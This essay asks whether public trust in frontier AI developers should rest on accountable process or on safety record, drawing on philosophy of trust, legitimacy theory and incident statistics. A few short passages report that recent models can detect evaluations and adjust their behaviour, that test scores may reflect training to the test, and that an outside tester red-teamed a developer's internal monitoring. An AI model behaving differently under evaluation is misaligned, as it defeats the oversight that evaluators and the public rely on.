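# Should trust in AI developers rest on legitimate process or on track record?

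## What it means to trust an AI developer

Trust in AI developers is the willingness of users, governments and the public to depend on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, even though outsiders can check only part of what those companies do. This trust could rest on legitimate process, meaning ways of making decisions that are fair, open to challenge and answerable to someone outside the company. Or it could rest on track record, meaning the good and bad results of the company's past conduct, judged against the amount of activity that could have caused harm. Courts, central banks and safety regulators faced this choice long before AI companies did. AI companies face it from a weak position because few people really trust the industry, as Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*.

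### Which decisions outsiders take on trust

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system as one that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Its developer is whoever trains it from scratch or significantly extends what it can do, which excludes a firm that only builds a product on another company's model. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) instead defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and a "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Such definitions go out of date quickly, and the California Department of Technology must advise by 1 January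 2027 on whether to change this one, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

Much of what matters for safety happens in testing, where the developer picks the dangers to look for, the conditions of each test and the result that would count as alarming. Californian law obliges large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, yet each developer defines the thresholds in its own framework, and the public gets summaries of the assessments, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Public documents rarely disclose the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Some outside testers do get in, but they usually work under private contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they look at and what they publish. Access of this sort is worth having all the same. David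 Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's own tests may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could confirm or refute. So even when a candid developer gives outsiders access to its data, it is also asking them to accept its judgement.

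A model can do consequential work inside the company that developed it before it is released, or without ever being released. It may write code for the next model, generate training data or help with safety research. Charnock and colleagues list what outsiders would need to know about this internal use, including how long models act without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and note that there is no standard procedure for reporting it. California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not trigger the public report that a release does. Instead, the developer periodically sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, which the office keeps confidential.

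The public tends to hear about this stage through the press. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), two researchers said that in many cases companies had not put internal safeguards in place. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that staff at two of the leading companies fear some unreleased models are too unsafe ever to release. This is good evidence that insiders are worried, but it doesn't establish whether they are right, and outsiders have no way to find out.

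The remaining decision is what to report, and the law has begun to make part of it for companies. A frontier developer must notify the Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But the category is narrow, and nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request. Theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves, qualifies in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury. Beyond what the law requires, companies may be disclosing less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), the average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That edition also introduced new indicators and rated several companies for the first time, so part of the fall may reflect harder criteria and a different set of companies.

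### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The other party must also be an agent of some kind, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. Predictability is not enough for trust. If a manager always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but it gives them reason not to trust the manager with bad news.

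The word "willingness" excludes much of what passes for trust in AI companies. Nickel and Vaesen (2012), in *Risk and Trust*, add that a person who relies on another only because they are coerced or have no alternative does not trust them. An office worker whose employer has installed a chatbot relies on its developer in this way. People who never use the product may also bear risks from it, for example when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers. Sales and user numbers are therefore poor evidence that the public trusts a developer.

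According to Mayer and colleagues, people decide whether to trust someone by judging that party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive, and integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. Because ability is specific to a domain, a judgement of trust has to specify what the party is trusted to do. A company may deserve trust to write reliable software but not to halt a lucrative release. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one person trusting another inside an organisation, and they excluded trust in whole social systems. When millions of people judge a company, benevolence is probably the weakest of the three, since a company can hardly be attached to strangers as a mentor is to a pupil, so trust has to rest mainly on ability and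 integrity.

Trust is an attitude toward a person or organization, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. Trust also differs from mere reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it breaks, but someone who trusted a friend and was let down may feel betrayed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this contrast from the philosopher Annette Baier and describes a long disagreement over what trust involves beyond reliance. Baier thought it was goodwill, while Katherine Hawley argued that to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive.

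Hawley's account suits companies better, because it does not require anyone to believe that a corporation cares about them. Developers do make commitments, for instance in safety frameworks, which are their published rules on which dangers they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Other writers hold that to trust someone is to judge the risk of relying on them to be low. If that is all trust is, process and track record are competing ways to predict risk, and trust should rest on whichever predicts it better. But if trust includes the expectation that a company will keep its word, a developer that quietly drops a promise has betrayed the public even if no harm follows.

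### What makes people trust, and what would justify it

What makes people trust an AI developer and what would justify that trust are separate questions, though arguments about AI companies often confuse them. The first is a matter for psychology and survey research, and the answer may include a chief executive's manner or a friend's use of the product. The second is a matter of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further distinguishes justified trust, which is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is trust in a party that really is trustworthy. An investor who studies a firm's accounts carefully but is deceived by skilful forgers has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while someone who trusts an honest firm because its logo is pleasant has well-grounded trust that is not justified.

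Trust needs stronger justification when the stakes are high. Nickel and Vaesen give the example of a person who organises a protest group under a repressive government and must decide whom to tell about it. Some philosophers hold that people need better evidence to be entitled to a belief when more depends on it, although the intuitions behind this view are disputed. A simpler reason, which does not rely on those intuitions, is that the trusted party often has more reason to break that trust when more is at stake. A developer choosing between a large market and a delay for safety is in that position, and the evidence that would justify trusting it to answer emails would not justify trusting it with that choice.

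### Relational trust and confidence

*Trust in Risk Management* (Earle, 2010), a review of empirical research, distinguishes two kinds of trust that people conflate in everyday speech. Relational trust rests on the relation between the person who trusts and the other party. Calculative trust, which Earle calls confidence, rests on the other party's past behaviour, on constraints on its future behaviour, or on both. The report *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* explains relational trust with a model that Earle helped develop, in which people extend social trust to an institution when they judge its intentions and values to be similar to their own. Someone with relational trust in an AI developer thinks that the people running it care about the right things. Someone with confidence in it may have no view of their characters, and relies instead on years without an accident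 or on a regulator with real powers.

The distinction between confidence and relational trust does not match the contrast between process and track record. Earle's scheme puts both past behaviour, such as a clean record, and constraints on future behaviour, such as a law that lets an outside body halt a release, under confidence. Choosing between rules and records is therefore choosing between two grounds for the same attitude. Procedures may also build relational trust, because a company that hears objections, gives reasons and lets affected people appeal may persuade them that it takes their interests seriously, even if the procedure seldom changes an outcome.

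Earle's scheme also casts doubt on the idea that a company's admirers and critics could reach agreement by looking at its record. The risk communication report describes a model in which social trust influences confidence, so people who already think an institution shares their values judge its performance more favorably. The scheme as a whole has decent but loose support, since Earle found most studies in the field "at least in part" consistent with it.

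Distinguishing trust from confidence helps diagnose why people doubt a developer. In *Trust, Confidence, and the 2008 Global Financial Crisis*, Earle (2009) observed that most commentators on the crisis used the two words interchangeably, and argued that either attitude can be appropriate, depending on the circumstances. Earle linked confidence with technical approaches to managing risk and trust with political ones. Better test results are the right kind of answer for people who doubt that a developer can secure its models, but they will do little for people who suspect that the company does not have their interests at heart.

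Mayer and colleagues' definition covers both attitudes, since a person may be willing to be vulnerable for either reason. Constraints fit the definition less well, because they reduce the vulnerability. Nickel and Vaesen give the example of a client hiring a dredging company. The client could rely on the company's reputation and on regulators, or could investigate its whole history and monitor every stage of the job. The more the client investigates and monitors, the less trust the client needs. Mayer and colleagues see another drawback: under strong controls, observers learn little about character from good behaviour, because they may attribute it to the controls. The public cannot monitor an AI developer the way a client can monitor a dredging company, so some other body must do it, and people then need less trust in the developer and more in that body.

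### Developer A and Developer B

Two imaginary companies illustrate these distinctions. Developer A has had no known incidents, meaning events in which a system or an organisation caused harm or came close to it. Nobody outside the company can inspect its tests, stop a release or require it to disclose anything. Developer B answers to an independent body that can stop a release, and it has had one incident, which it disclosed. Both have offered equally capable models to equally many people for equally long, so neither has had more chances to fail.

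A's record is some evidence, but A is its only source, and an outsider cannot tell whether A has had no incidents or has not disclosed them. B's incident is evidence against its ability, though disclosing it is evidence of its integrity. This fits the account of Mayer and colleagues, in which a good or bad result changes what people believe about the other party's ability, benevolence or integrity, depending on how they explain the result. The incident also counts against the independent body if the harm came from a release that the body had allowed. In Earle's terms, A and B both offer grounds for confidence, A from past behaviour and B mainly from constraint, and either might also win relational trust.

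Real developers fall between A and B. California law forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report some incidents, so they face more outside control than A does. But the law gives no one the power to stop a release, which B's independent body has.

### Three meanings of holding up after an incident

Suppose a new incident comes to light at each company. The claim that trust in A or B "holds up" could mean three things.

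One possible goal after an incident is that trust does not fall. Surveys can measure this, and a company's communications staff would aim for it, but it is a doubtful goal. Trust may stay level because few people heard of the incident or because the company told them little. If the incident showed that the developer did not deserve trust, people would be wrong to trust it as much as before.

It could mean that trust falls only as far as the evidence warrants. People can fall short of this standard by ignoring a serious warning or by panicking over a minor fault that the company caught early. Applying it takes a judgement about what the incident revealed, which can't be read off a survey. If A had concealed the incident, people would also have reason to doubt its earlier years without reported incidents, and a steep fall in trust would be proportionate. At B, the independent body could look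 for earlier incidents and publish what it found, so the same event might warrant a smaller fall, provided that the body is competent and really independent.

It could also mean that trust falls and later recovers. One then has to say how far and how soon it recovers, and why, because trust can return when a company repairs what went wrong or merely when people forget.

The three meanings can lead to opposite judgments of the same company. Suppose that trust in A stays level because A described the incident as trivial and nobody could check, while trust in B drops sharply and recovers after the independent body publishes its inquiry. A did better if the standard is that trust should not fall. But if the incident was serious and the inquiry showed that B had repaired the fault, only trust in B followed the evidence.

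## Process legitimacy and the argument for it

In the Developer B example, trust recovered because people accepted an independent body's published inquiry. They had good reason to accept it only if the body had the standing to judge the company. Process legitimacy is standing that comes from the way a body makes its decisions. The argument for basing trust on it is partly moral, about who may expose the public to risk, and partly evidential, about what good procedures predict.

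### Acceptance and the right to decide

"Legitimacy" can mean that people accept an authority, or that the authority has a right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber used it in the first sense, calling a regime legitimate if its subjects believe that it rules rightfully, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or respect for law. Philosophers more often use it in the second sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains. An authority can have either without the other. A dictator may win acceptance through propaganda without having any right to rule. An honest food regulator may lose acceptance because of a rumour and still have the right to inspect kitchens.

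Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean acceptance and argues that good performance does not secure it. Social media platforms let far more people speak publicly, yet the public came to question why a handful of firms should decide whose speech spreads. Studies of fair procedures also measure acceptance. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, used repeated surveys during a large land-use dispute and found that people's views of the fairness of the process were related to their trust in the authority and their willingness to accept its decision. A company can learn from such findings how to win acceptance, but not whether it deserves it. It could hold a courteous consultation, ignore the results and still be more popular afterwards. The moral argument for process therefore has to be about who has the right to decide.

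### Legitimacy from procedures and from results

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on familiarity, when people take an organisation for granted. People can morally approve of an organisation's results or its methods. A hospital has consequential legitimacy if people approve of it because its patients recover, and procedural legitimacy if they approve because its surgeons are qualified and wash their hands. Procedural legitimacy matters most where results are hard to see. Preventing a catastrophe is among the hardest results to see, because a catastrophe that a company narrowly prevented looks the same from outside as one that was never likely.

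The political scientist Fritz Scharpf made a similar distinction about the European Union. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what citizens want because citizens took part in making them, and output legitimacy when they solve citizens' problems. Input legitimacy is not quite the same as procedural legitimacy, since a panel of expert judges may follow impeccable methods without any public participation. A developer's safety record supports only a narrow kind of output legitimacy, because it covers the harm the developer avoided and the public also wants other things from AI.

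Either process or track record can fail without the other. In an example from *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026), a hiring system recommends each group of applicants at the right rate but gives no applicant a way to correct a mistake. Conversely, a transparent and easily used system may produce bad results for one group for years. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy et al., 2016) describes two matching kinds of attack. A "performance challenge" is a complaint that an organisation does its job badly, and a "value challenge" is a complaint that it should not be doing that job at all, however well it does it. A good safety record is an answer to people who think a developer careless, but not to people who ask why a private company should decide how much risk they bear.

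### What makes a procedure legitimate

People affected by a decision need voice, meaning a chance to put their views to the decision-makers beforehand. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases this on the democratic principle that the public should have input into decisions that affect it, and applies the principle to AI systems that influence loans and university admissions. The decision-makers need neutrality, which means applying the same rules to every company and every objector, and independence, which means that the company cannot choose, pay or dismiss them as it likes. They need both because an official with no ties to a developer may still be prejudiced against it, and a fair-minded employee of the developer still depends on it for a salary.

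After a decision, people need published reasons, a right to challenge the decision before someone who did not make it, and a body with the power to stop the company. Abiri suggests providing some of this for AI through public rulebooks with a log of changes, short letters explaining decisions that have serious consequences, and an impartial review that has published deadlines and can correct the rule as well as the individual result.

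*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) turns requirements like these into questions and uses them to rate real institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration does well on accountability. It reviews medical devices that use AI before they go on sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, hears outside advisers, and can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend, does worse because its maker treats the method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, which could not check the method, let judges consult the tool but required written warnings and forbade them to let the score determine a sentence. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the COMPAS case shows how much the elements depend on one another. Defendants can appeal, but they have little to argue about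 without the reasons behind their scores.

### Engineering practice and paper compliance

A developer can do excellent engineering without any of these elements. It may test its models thoroughly, have a second engineer review every change, release in stages and rehearse its response to a break-in. These practices make harm less likely, but the developer can still decide alone how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Good engineering helps a system work as its makers intend, while process legitimacy concerns who may set the acceptable level of risk and what other people can do if they disagree.

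An organisation can have the paperwork for a process without following it. The accounting professor Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often examine an organisation's control systems instead of its actual work, so organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. The audit then reassures the public, though the work has changed little. Scholars of organisations call this gap between formal rules and daily practice "decoupling". Deephouse and colleagues cite a classic argument that adopting the expected structures protects an organisation "from having its conduct questioned". If so, an empty procedure can be worse than none, because it discourages scrutiny. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) make a similar complaint about AI ethics in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, where a technical explanation of a model's output may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing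 to the person affected.

An outsider can judge whether a procedure constrains a company by asking whether it has ever changed something the company wanted to do. This test is imperfect, because a company that expects a strict review may never submit a bad plan. But if a review body has never delayed a release or published a disagreement, outsiders have little evidence that it has any effect.

### The moral argument

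In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and a member of his family complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that the company wronged such residents even though the risk never turned into harm. They call the wrong domination, which in the republican tradition of political philosophy means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will and with impunity. The self-driving car companies had moved their tests to Arizona, where regulation was lax, and no rule required anyone to consult the residents.

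The same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers in four steps:

1. Developers impose risks of serious harm on people who never agreed to bear them.
2. Imposing such risks requires an authorisation that the people exposed can contest.
3. A record without harm does not supply that authorisation.
4. Developers therefore need contestable authorisation, however good their record.

Most people never agreed to the risks of AI development. Users accept terms of service, but the risks also fall on people who never use the products. There is at most a weak form of consent in what a defender of the companies could argue, that citizens agree indirectly because their legislatures could ban the work and have not. A legislature that has not understood a risk has not approved it, and people in other countries had no vote.

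The word "impose" is harder to defend. Maheshwari and Nyholm define imposing a risk as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to someone else. A developer may argue that a rival would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, or that its own model helps defenders more than attackers. If either claim is true of a release, the developer may not have raised anyone's risk. But outsiders cannot easily check such claims, and a company has an interest in believing them. The objection may defeat the argument in particular cases, but someone independent still has to decide which ones.

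Ordinary firms and individuals also impose risks on others, which is a problem for the claim that such risks require authorisation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) gives the examples of a driver whose brakes may fail on the way to work and an electrical appliance that may start a fire. If everyone had an absolute right against exposure to risk, almost nothing would be permissible. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways to avoid this paralysis. One is to count only risks above some threshold as violations, which requires justifying where the threshold is set. The other is to allow people to infringe the right if they compensate those they expose. The paper finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that, without a good account of the threshold, paralysis seems fatal to the right.

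*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* takes a more promising approach. It holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive. Ordinary firms fit this pattern reasonably well. A carmaker works under safety standards and liability law, which people can contest in court and through elections, so it has a general authorisation and does not need every pedestrian's consent.

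The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. A company needs further authorisation when existing law does not effectively control a serious risk, compensation could not repair the harm, and the people exposed cannot avoid it. This covers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not a chatbot that gives poor recipes. Developers would need no special permission if general law came to control these risks well. Maheshwari and Nyholm treat domination as a matter of degree, so partial regulation reduces the wrong without removing it.

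The claim that a harmless record is not authorisation rests on a comparison with slavery. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, describes the Roman view that slaves were unfree however much latitude their masters gave them, because that latitude depended on the master's will. Likewise, a developer that has harmed nobody may only have chosen well so far. Niko Kolodny has challenged the weight that Pettit's school gives to freedom from another's will, and defends democracy as a way to avoid subordinating some people to others. The objection to an unaccountable developer can still hold on Kolodny's view, since the developer's decisions subordinate other people's safety to its own judgement.

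Joseph Raz's theory of authority is a more direct challenge. On his "service conception", an authority is legitimate if people are likely to comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. A patient who wants to recover, for example, will usually do better by following a competent doctor's instructions on dosage. A long record of sound judgement is evidence that an authority meets this condition, so on Raz's view it could help to establish authority.

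But a developer that releases a dangerous model is not giving instructions to the people it endangers, so the theory does not obviously apply to that relationship. Critics such as the philosopher David Estlund also object that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. Raz replied that knowledge may still be necessary for authority, even if the objection shows that it is not sufficient. He thus keeps a role for competence but concedes that competence alone is not enough, which is what the moral argument needs.

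An emergency might justify an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. A developer might claim to be in this position if it believes it must build powerful AI before a less careful rival does. But it would struggle to meet the evidence condition, given the lack of settled methods that Cotra described.

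The moral argument is about what developers may do, so it needs a further step to support a conclusion about trust. Trust has to be willing, and people who can neither refuse nor contest a risk are merely exposed to it. A procedure they can contest gives them some say over whether to accept the risk. The procedure does not make the developer more competent, so a person could consistently believe that a company has no right to release a model and that the release will go well.

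### The evidential argument

People who reject the moral argument may still have reason to care about procedure. A new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had, so a developer's record may be weak evidence about the new model. A procedure still applies to the next decision. If outside reviewers can examine test results, question them and delay a release, the company has a reason to look for faults that have never caused an incident. Good procedures may therefore predict good conduct in conditions the record does not cover.

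The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as a defence of democracy, helps explain why a procedure might lead to better decisions. Suppose that several reviewers must decide whether a model is safe to release, and that each independently has a 60 percent chance of being right. A majority of three will be right about 65 percent of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648), and a majority of eleven about 75 percent of the time. But if each reviewer has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three will be right about 35 percent of the time, which is worse than one reviewer alone. The reviewers' independence also matters, because eleven reviewers who all rely on the company's summary will tend to make the same mistakes.

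Reviewers of frontier models may lack both the knowledge and the independent information they need. Rost argues that oversight depends on overseers' ability to evaluate what they oversee, and notes that recent models can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A procedure that works well for medical devices may therefore be much less informative about frontier models, even with the same hearings, published reasons and powers.

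A sceptic may also object that people can know a procedure works only by looking at its record. This is largely right, and the evidential argument still needs a track record. Besides counting the harms a company caused, outsiders can look at how often its reviewers caught errors, how serious the errors were, and what the company did about them. Small errors are more common than catastrophes, so this record can accumulate faster, but it is useful only if the procedure handles small and large errors in similar ways.

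Estlund's epistemic proceduralism connects the evidential argument with the moral one. Estlund objects to the pure proceduralist view that a fair process is enough to make its decisions legitimate, because flipping a coin is also fair. But if only correct decisions were legitimate, people who thought a decision was wrong would have no reason to treat it as binding. Estlund therefore considers a procedure's decisions legitimate if people with any reasonable point of view could accept that it does better than chance and is the best, or nearly the best, of those that do. Its decisions are then legitimate even when they are wrong, much as a mistaken jury verdict still has force.

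A legitimate procedure has to be open to the people it affects and good at finding the right answer. By this standard, a board of citizens who never see a developer's test results would fail, even if a lottery chose them fairly. A panel of brilliant company scientists would also fail if critics had good reason to reject it as partial.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Developer A, which has no known incidents and answers to nobody, really does have an excellent safety record. It still lacks process legitimacy, because it could lower its standards next year and nobody could stop it. Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that domination is likely to make imposing a risk impermissible, whatever the benefits. This seems too strong, because if the only available oversight body were so incompetent that it would make releases more dangerous, the public would have good reason to leave A alone for now. But the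 public would also have reason to build a better body, and A's good results would not give it a right to remain unaccountable.

Suppose an accountable body hears every objection, publishes its reasons and then votes for a reckless release. A pure proceduralist would call the decision legitimate. Estlund might too, if the body usually decides well and has made an honest mistake, but a pattern of reckless votes would undermine the claim that the procedure does better than chance. Writing about global institutions, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that an institution loses its legitimacy if it contributes to grave injustice, however it reaches its decisions. A vote by one country's regulator also gives no authorisation on behalf of people elsewhere who bear the risk. Even if the vote was legitimate, the developer should not treat it as proof of safety, because a body can have the right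 to decide and still be wrong.

A faultless procedure with no power to stop anything has the opposite weakness. A panel might be independent, hear everyone, and publish careful findings that the developer is free to ignore. Its findings are useful evidence, and publishing them may make a dangerous release embarrassing. But embarrassment only partly removes the developer's impunity, since a company that expects a large profit may accept the embarrassment. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on the company's platforms and issues reasoned opinions, shows a related limit. Abiri argues that such a board can help to legitimate how a company moderates speech, but not the fact that the company holds so much power over speech.

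### The objection to Claude's constitution

The process behind Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, has some of these elements and lacks others. The document sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and the reasons for them, and anyone can read, copy and criticise it. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, objects that open licensing is not open governance. Anthropic chose which experts to consult and which values should take priority, and the people Claude affects had no power over those choices. Belshaw worries that the document is good enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules.

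Publishing the constitution still has some value, because it lets outsiders compare Claude's behaviour with the rules and point out discrepancies. Many private organisations also write their own rules without a public vote, as newspapers do with their editorial policies. On the narrower version of the moral argument, the need for outside authorisation is greatest for rules about serious risks, such as help with weapons, and slight for rules about Claude's tone of voice.

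The constitution also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This may be a useful safeguard, but Anthropic trains the model and can rewrite the document, so the restraint lasts only as long as the company wants it to, much as a servant's good treatment depends on a master's kindness. Belshaw adds that the constitution governs what Claude does, not whether the company should build such a model at all.

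Abiri has proposed that citizens deliberate on the principles that guide AI systems, which would give the public a say in writing them. To pass Estlund's test, the process would also have to be good at reaching sound decisions. To do that, citizens would need expert help and information about how models behave, much of which only the developers now have.

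## Track record and what it can prove

People who cannot examine a developer's procedures, or who doubt that the procedures work, can still look at its track record. This compares the company's results with its exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. People arguing about AI companies often count incidents without considering exposure.

### Results over exposure

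Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026). But its fleet also grew, and the company's crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026, so the higher count doesn't mean its cars became three times as dangerous. A low count can also mislead, since a company with no crashes may have no cars on the road.

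Often nobody publishes the exposure, such as miles driven, that is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. US rules require operators of self-driving cars to report crashes but not miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, could therefore calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which volunteers its mileage, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For 2021 to 2024, the institute attributed 50 crashes serious enough for a police report to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, both rivals of Waymo. Without the mileage, those counts do not show which of the two was safer.

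Exposure also has to be measured in the right unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a plane's flight-control computers are most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, so counting failures per flight may make more sense than counting them per hour. For an AI developer, days are a reasonable unit for theft of a model's weights, because thieves can try on any day. Hours of unsupervised work suit the harm a model might do when acting on its own. A billion conversations about recipes and homework give hardly any exposure to the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, because almost none of those users wanted to build one.

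### The argument from conduct

The argument for resting trust on a track record has three premises. First, conduct is better evidence than promises, because promises are easy to make. Second, outcomes reflect conduct, so a company with good results over a lot of activity has probably been careful. Third, the future will resemble the past, so a careful company will probably stay careful. If so, a developer with a good record deserves more trust than one with a bad record or none.

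People choose dentists by track record, and they are right to, because a dentist treats thousands of patients, the patients notice when something goes wrong, and next year's fillings will be much like this year's. A track record is weaker evidence about AI developers because there are fewer cases to judge them by, their failures are harder to notice, and their future work will be less like their past work.

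### Outcomes that nobody sees

A company that delays a profitable release because of a bad test result gives better evidence of its priorities than one that promises to do so. But outsiders seldom see this conduct directly. They see the outcomes that become public, and if the company is the only source for them, relying on its record partly means taking its word.

Some harms stay hidden even when nobody conceals them. A fraud victim rarely learns whether a model wrote the email. A thief who copies a model's weights may wait years before using them, and in the meantime the developer's record looks clean. Even though car crashes leave physical evidence, human drivers don't report around half of them, including a third of those that injure someone, according to IIHS.

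Candour can make a record look worse than it is. IIHS's researchers discarded about a quarter of the crash reports that self-driving companies had filed, in some cases because no real crash had taken place. Of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, they judged only 22 percent serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. Until 2025 the rules required companies to log even a scraped undercarriage, so part of the fall in Waymo's crash rate may come from the change in the rules. Comparing the raw reports with police statistics would have counted minor crashes against the companies that ordinary drivers don't report.

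### Luck

Good outcomes can follow from reckless decisions. If a developer skips its safety tests to beat a rival and the model turns out to be harmless, its record looks the same as that of a developer that ran them.

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, which psychologists call outcome bias. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to judge decisions that other people had made. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients but gives the rest less pain and a longer life. The patient lived in one version and died in another, but the physician had the same information beforehand in both. Across the experiments, participants tended to rate the thinking as better, and the person who decided as more competent, when things had turned out well. They were also more willing to hand the decision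 over to that person, which is close to trusting them. When asked, participants agreed that outcomes should not affect such judgements, but they let them do so anyway.

Outcomes can still be evidence. Baron and Hershey's participants already knew the odds, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the patient's death. But the public does not know what odds an AI developer accepted when it released a model, so a disaster is a reason to suspect that the odds were bad. The strength of that reason depends on how often careful companies also have disasters, which one can calculate.

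Outcomes also depend on other people. Enrico reported that Waymo had 186 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2026 up to early October, and that the robotaxi was standing still in 82 of them. That does not settle who was at fault, but it would be odd to treat all 186 as evidence about the software's driving. Harm from an AI model likewise often involves a criminal who misused it or a business that installed it badly. To separate the developer's part in the harm from theirs, and from luck, an investigator needs to know what the developer knew when it made its decision, which is usually recorded in internal documents.

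### The rule of three

If every incident came to light and luck were the only problem, a simple calculation would show how much a clean record rules out.

Let *p* be the chance of an incident on any one day, and suppose that the days are independent of one another. The chance of a clean day is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean days in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually set the limit at 5 percent, so they look for the value of *p* at which

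(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who read of operations with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies it to drugs. If none of 1,000 patients in a trial has a bad reaction, the rate among later patients could still be as high as about 0.3 percent.

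If Developer A, the imaginary company with no known incidents, has gone 1,000 days without one, the rule allows a daily rate of up to 3/1,000, or 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, the chance of getting through a year without an incident is 0.997³⁶⁵, or about 33 percent. Nearly three years without an incident are therefore compatible with a 67 percent chance of at least one in the next year.

The limit rises if some incidents stay hidden. If only one incident in ten becomes public, the daily chance of a visible incident is *p*/10, and the same 1,000 days rule out only values of *p* above about 3 percent.

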